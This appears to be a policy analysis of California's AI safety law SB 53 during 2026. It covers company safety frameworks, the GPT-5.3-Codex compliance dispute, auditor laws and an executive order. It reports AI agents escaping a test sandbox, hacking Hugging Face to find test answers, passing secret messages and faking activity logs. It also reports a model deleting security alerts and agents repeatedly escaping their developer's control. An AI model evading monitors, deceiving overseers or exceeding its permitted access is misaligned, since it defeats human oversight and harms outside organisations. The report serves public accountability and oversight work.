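SB 53 lets the companies it covers write most of the rules themselves, so its effect in early 2026 depended on what they wrote and whether anyone enforced those rules. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

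### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic already had a safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. It kept that policy as a voluntary one and wrote the new framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by what they can do.

This choice matters because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but not every safety policy it publishes. Writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, Gallagher objected in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy and dropped its central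 promise, to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for separating the two documents. It wanted the voluntary policy to describe best practice even where that went beyond the law, and a company that can be sued over a promise will hesitate to make an experimental one. But in December it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly abandoned its best-known commitment, apparently without triggering SB 53.

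OpenAI also chose to have two documents. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on May 28, almost five months after the law took effect, and said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach. The differences between the two are easiest to see in cybersecurity, where the new framework repeats much of the older one's wording.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
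|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| A model that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "High": security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment | "Tier 2": no specific safeguards |
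| A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems by itself | "Critical": halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no specific safeguards |

The newer document covers much smaller disasters, as SB 53 requires. Instead of specific safeguards, it has a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Only the older document promises to halt development. OpenAI wrote that the two together describe its practices, so a lawyer could argue that the older promises still count. But OpenAI named only the newer document as its framework under SB 53.

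### Thresholds, promises and outside assessors

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revised their existing frameworks during 2026. Most of the five companies' thresholds describe in words what a dangerous model could do, which leaves room for judgment about whether a model has reached a given threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but in 2025 the company replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates".

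xAI's August 2025 framework had a numerical limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect. It illustrates both the advantage of a number, since outsiders could spot the problem at once, and how little a number achieves if the company can decide afterward which models it applies to.

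Google's main commitment raises a similar difficulty. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred, plausibly but without proof, that the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model. If so, Google may have been required to publish a transparency report a week earlier.

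The companies promise little about outside assessors. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which doesn't commit it to doing so. But it gave early access to the model at the center of the dispute described below to two private evaluators, Apollo Research and Irregular, and to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes. In about 10 hours, the British testers found a general way around the model's safeguards against harmful hacking requests, and OpenAI published that result.

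Anthropic has gone further in its stated commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with committing to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta establish independent audits.

### Cal OES's reporting portal

Cal OES, whose cybersecurity center runs the reporting portal, said mandatory reporting was needed because developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient to protect the public.

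*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online commentary on the statute, says the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". That importance was hard to observe in the first half of 2026, because incident reports are confidential and no annual summary was due yet. An outsider could learn that a developer had reported an incident only if someone chose to disclose it.

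### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can write software and carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. It was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one test, set in simulated networks, it succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. In one scenario, the model set off the network's alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed its task.

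The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Misalignment here means the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". This requirement concerned OpenAI's use of the model inside the company, though much of the public argument was about its release to customers.

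The safeguards column has no further condition, but the risk column describes what could go wrong "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both abilities might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

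**OpenAI's reply.** OpenAI held that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify it in a future version. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgment of OpenAI's internal safety advisers.

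Critics rejected this explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on tests of long independent tasks.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A separate rule in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the cybersecurity entry would add almost nothing to that rule. OpenAI can reply that the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and that they serve little purpose if the risk is absent.

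*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a neutral commentary posted on LessWrong before the dispute, interpreted the passage to mean that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This gives some support to the Midas Project's interpretation, but the word "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The model solved none of Irregular's tests that involve planning and carrying out a cyberattack in several stages, but the American government's testers saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. When a safeguard depends on an ability that a company cannot measure well, the company has to decide whether to assume the model has it. OpenAI had assumed the worst about the model's hacking skills,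 but not about its autonomy.

OpenAI also wrote that because it monitored internal use after the fact, the monitoring was not adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. Whether OpenAI complied with its framework therefore depends on how the framework is interpreted. If the requirement applied and OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, it would struggle to argue that it had met the standard.

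In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher, writing after March 20, complained that companies were breaking their own rules and that "no one is making them" comply.

SB 53's disclosure rules can help expose a possible breach. The Midas Project found this one by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, without a leak or an investigation. But nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute before the model's release, and afterward it could reach a judge only if the state sued.

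The dispute also shows how a company can affect its own legal duties by explaining what it meant by a promise. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change, but does not explain how to distinguish one from a clarification, which only restates an existing promise. OpenAI's note in the system card narrowed the most natural reading of its promise, so there was a good argument for treating the note as a material change.

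Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. But the dispute gives developers another reason to promise less. The framework OpenAI published in May contains no requirement like the one in dispute. If OpenAI released another model with the same abilities today, the Midas Project would have much weaker grounds for alleging a violation.

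### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that public assessments can help regulators check whether frameworks meet legal requirements. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so the main assessments from 2026 measure how good the frameworks are or how openly companies revise them, not whether companies obey the law.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its Summer 2026 index in July. It collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their scores. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI failed overall.

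The panel found that the companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the laws had an effect. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The panel advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, and to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

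The grades reflect the panel's judgment of good practice. One panelist, Stuart Russell, supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored both bills. The institute kept each panelist's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much any one member affected the result.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. For each significant change, Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned about it.

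When companies published such an account with a revision, they did not mention 30 percent of the changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the general subject but did not make clear what had changed. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less open about these than about improvements. The table shows revisions since SB 53 took effect.

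| Document | Significant changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not mentioned by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Meta's framework, version 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 34 |
| xAI's framework, June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

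Meta's revision mostly added promises, and Google DeepMind's strengthened more promises than it weakened. Zhu's collection contains no numbered version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after April 2025, so OpenAI had apparently not published the clarification it promised in February by the time Zhu's study came out in September.

xAI's revision raises a legal question. Zhu found no published explanation of any kind for the 44 changes. If this is the document that xAI relies on for SB 53, and if the changes together amount to a material modification, xAI should have published a justification within 30 days. Zhu did not accuse the company of breaking the law, and the statute does not define "material modification".

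Zhu also found that companies were no more open about their revisions after January 1, 2026, than before. This is a weak test of SB 53, since over a third of the later changes come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which Anthropic keeps separate from its compliance framework. One of the changes Anthropic left out of its announcement moved its promises of security audits from the voluntary policy to a compliance document. If SB 53 binds Anthropic to that document, the promises became easier to enforce.

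The study also has a methodological weakness. AI models did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu alone settled the disputed cases. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 30 percent figure is more dependable than the combined 64 percent.

As a remedy, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would take little work, because a company already knows what it has edited. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised changelogs for their compliance frameworks. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

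### Carnegie's advice on implementation

On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to implementing the law. Three of its contributors now work for organizations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group whose advice shaped SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at Cal OES, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The guide lists all three moves and attributes the contributors' work to their previous positions.

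*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic design, which it traces to the working group's "trust but verify" approach. The guide treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and calls it a "critical first step" that should not be the last. It notes that some risks are no longer hypothetical, because since the law passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

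They identify three areas in which California will need to do more. It needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models. It must also make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, a gap that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed. Finally, it has to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

Singer and colleagues also think early implementation decisions matter because they may guide California's approach for years. Officials must work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Cal OES can decide on its own how to sort reports, but changing which companies are covered would take new legislation, and requiring more detailed frameworks probably would too.

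The guide describes SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That overstates the law, which gives neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES an express right to test a model or inspect a developer's records. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the public evidence about the model's autonomy came from OpenAI's own system card.

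## The July 2026 intrusion that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no access to the open internet. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no human direction. Hundreds of agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test.

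Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing which model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents behind the intrusion were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

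In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that gave more details. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, summarizes their findings. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

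Other companies had similar problems. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems after a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. Meta reported its own breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

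SB 53's reporting duty covers unreleased models, so OpenAI had to report the event only if it was one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

SB 53 covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents had at some point gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. Even if that access extended to model weights, there was no known injury.

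Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was known to be hurt, so the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis by Arnold and Llerena (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, described the monetary harm as limited. An argument from what might have happened is weaker here than in the power grid example, because it is less obvious how a break-in at Hugging Face could have cost $1 billion.

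The intrusion is most naturally described as a loss of control, which SB 53 covers only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining category is deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that one could argue the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had evaded its restrictions and tried to cheat on its test, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task. Public information at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood findings make deception much easier to argue, because a faked activity log misleads anyone who relies on it to monitor an agent.

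The law's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skills in a controlled setting, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it was meant to include an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test will elicit some concealment. But it would have to explain why the test encouraged agents to conceal things from OpenAI itself.

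Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. They pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that the harm at Hugging Face was far from mass injury or enormous property damage.

There is also a reasonable case that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident, based on the evidence available by the end of August, though a court could well disagree. Under the law, the deception must demonstrate a greater risk, but a catastrophe doesn't have to have been close. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that lasted days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the agents had attacked a hospital or a water system instead, OpenAI's monitoring would probably not have caught them any sooner.

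Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. According to Arnold and Llerena, officials would still have needed to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. The two lawyers also thought the law put the steps in the wrong order. A developer must determine both whether a model deceived it and whether the model became more dangerous before it has to report anything, but it often cannot tell until someone investigates.

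### The August hearing

On August 10 the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on frontier AI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That makes sense for an ordinary data breach, but in this incident a developer's own unreleased model broke into another company, Hugging Face.

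Snow's conclusion was easier to defend on August 10 than later that month, after METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. The committees' background paper for the hearing had also described the reporting duty as covering only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. It left out deception, the one kind of incident that might have applied.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality adds to the uncertainty, because OpenAI may have voluntarily sent Cal OES a report without the public knowing. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

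### What SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft would have required

No court or agency has applied SB 1047 or the earlier draft of SB 53 to the event, so any claim about whether they would have covered it is an inference from their wording.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report of the intrusion. Its definition of an incident included a covered model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. It did not require injury or deception, and it had no exception for evaluations. The intrusion fit both descriptions. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only inside the test. The models' training compute is not public, but they were very likely large enough to be covered models.

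An incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have objected that breaking into Hugging Face was far from causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If that objection failed, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 might have mattered most before the attack. If the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May met the bill's definition, the Attorney General would have heard about it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. It is impossible to tell whether the activity met the definition, because that period was outside the scope OpenAI set for METR and Redwood.

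The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have come closer to covering the event. It counted deception even without evidence of increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs might have been enough. It also counted loss of control that damaged property. The Attorney General could have argued that Hugging Face's compromised servers qualified, though an intruder who only copies data arguably does not damage property.

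That version would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Less than a month after the intrusion became public, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The final law did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

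Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several triggers for a report. He had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. The two views are compatible, since he had described SB 53 as a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the wording of SB 1047 supports his claim about reporting.

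It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the state could by then have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take more measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. But the state's binding audit rules were not due until 2027. The bill also required companies to assess a model and add safeguards before using it, but it exempted reasonable evaluations, and OpenAI would presumably have described its test as one. OpenAI would still have had to put protections against misuse in place before training the model, and to be able to shut it down. However, being able to shut a model down helps only if someone notices the problem, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

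Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 3 the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

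OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, since it didn't require anyone to be hurt, but not a model that took over only its developer's own systems. OpenAI also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls. This would go well beyond SB 53, which leaves safety measures to each company's framework instead of prescribing them.

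Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Calvin found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the proposal because many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized companies that complained about a reckless race while fighting "commonsense guardrails".

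Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could build a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. Start-ups would be largely unaffected if the new rules, like most of SB 53's duties, applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they benefited OpenAI.

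OpenAI made its request in the final days of the legislative session, when, according to Politico, it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time. OpenAI's definition was also narrower than the one Arnold and Llerena had recommended a month earlier. They wanted developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm resulted, as well as unexpected events that revealed dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also wanted to give an agency the power to refine the list and investigate. To reduce the burden of reporting, they suggested that developers could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem.

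### A proposed safety pact

In early September Wiener and legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading AI companies to jointly negotiate a safety pact. Third parties would verify that the companies kept to it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators named it the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and said it should not replace government action. They proposed it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

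Outside verification would make such a pact more credible than promises that each company checks for itself, but a company could refuse to join. The Next Web reported that a Google DeepMind employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to broader laws. He announced an investigation in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He later disclosed that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta could also draw on an agreement from 2025, when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring and the company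 accepted binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). A public nuisance claim treats OpenAI's conduct as a danger to the community at large.

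The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the same facts might also support a claim under that law.

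The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53's capped penalties. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties.

The complaint contains some evidence of how much SB 53's reporting rules leave out. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these cases may have been minor, but SB 53 required OpenAI to report only those that met its narrow definitions. The state still does not have the details. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

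An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its strengthened safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not bear on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

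Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same court under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups cited the Hugging Face attack and several later cases, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's reporting rules, so the groups could not have sued for a breach of them.

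## The 2026 executive order and the proposals to restore shutdown and audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI systems. Nine days later he ordered state officials to study mandatory audits and a "kill switch" for frontier models, neither of which SB 53 requires. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

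### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, directs the Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organizations, auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending or removing them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. A certified organization may charge those companies market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on its findings.

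SB 813 contains no safety standards. It requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify some.

Developers do not have to hire a certified organization or undergo any audit before building or releasing a model. McNerney called the framework "voluntary" in a California State Senate press release.

If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a certified organization audits a model made by Alder, the invented large developer, and the model later damages a hospital's computers. Alder could show the jury the audit as evidence that it took care, and the hospital could reply that the audit missed an obvious danger. The hospital could not win just by proving that Alder failed to meet one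 of the standards, because SB 813 does not make that failure a ground for liability.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, an earlier draft would have given developers with a certificate an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, according to a California Senate analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually take opposite sides in liability disputes, both opposed the earlier draft. The Senate accepted the final text, without the defense, by 37 to 0.

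AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines this as an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

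Auditors must also avoid financial and personal ties that would compromise their judgment, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban on taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now join the company right after giving it a favorable report, provided the two did not discuss the job during the audit.

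AB 1405 does not require developers to undergo audits either. Together the two laws could create a supply of trustworthy auditors, but developers would hire them only if customers or insurers insisted, or if they wanted evidence for a future lawsuit. The law firm WilmerHale still expects outside audits to become more important to compliance (*California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

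### The order of September 18

Newsom gave his reasons in the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26*. He cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also noted that some AI industry leaders were asking for stricter rules.

The order first sped up work on the two new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its rules for certifying verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The agency must also set up the register of auditors by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because a governor cannot rewrite a statute.

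Newsom then gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He wanted to know whether four measures were technically feasible and likely to work:

1. requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their labs, for periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce;
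3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking continually that it works;
4. widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of losses of control, including those that large developers had recently reported.

These questions were far more specific than the task Newsom gave the working group in 2024, to help develop "practical guardrails". The fourth question reopened a decision from September 2025, when Wiener removed most near misses from SB 53's list of incidents.

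The second measure would achieve little by itself. If Alder's framework promised only to "consider appropriate testing", an auditor could truthfully confirm that Alder had considered it. An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against, and under the order's wording a verification organization would have decided which standards were adequate. Private auditors would then have had much of the power to decide how safe a frontier model must be.

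On September 23 the governor's office named four advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI;
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House science office;
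- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

None of the advisers had led the earlier working group, whose three leaders wrote their report as independent scholars. The Government Operations Agency was responsible for the new report and consulted the advisers and Cal OES.

### Standards and testing

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its most basic proposal is for the state to set minimum safety standards, instead of letting each large developer set its own, as SB 53 does. They would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost.

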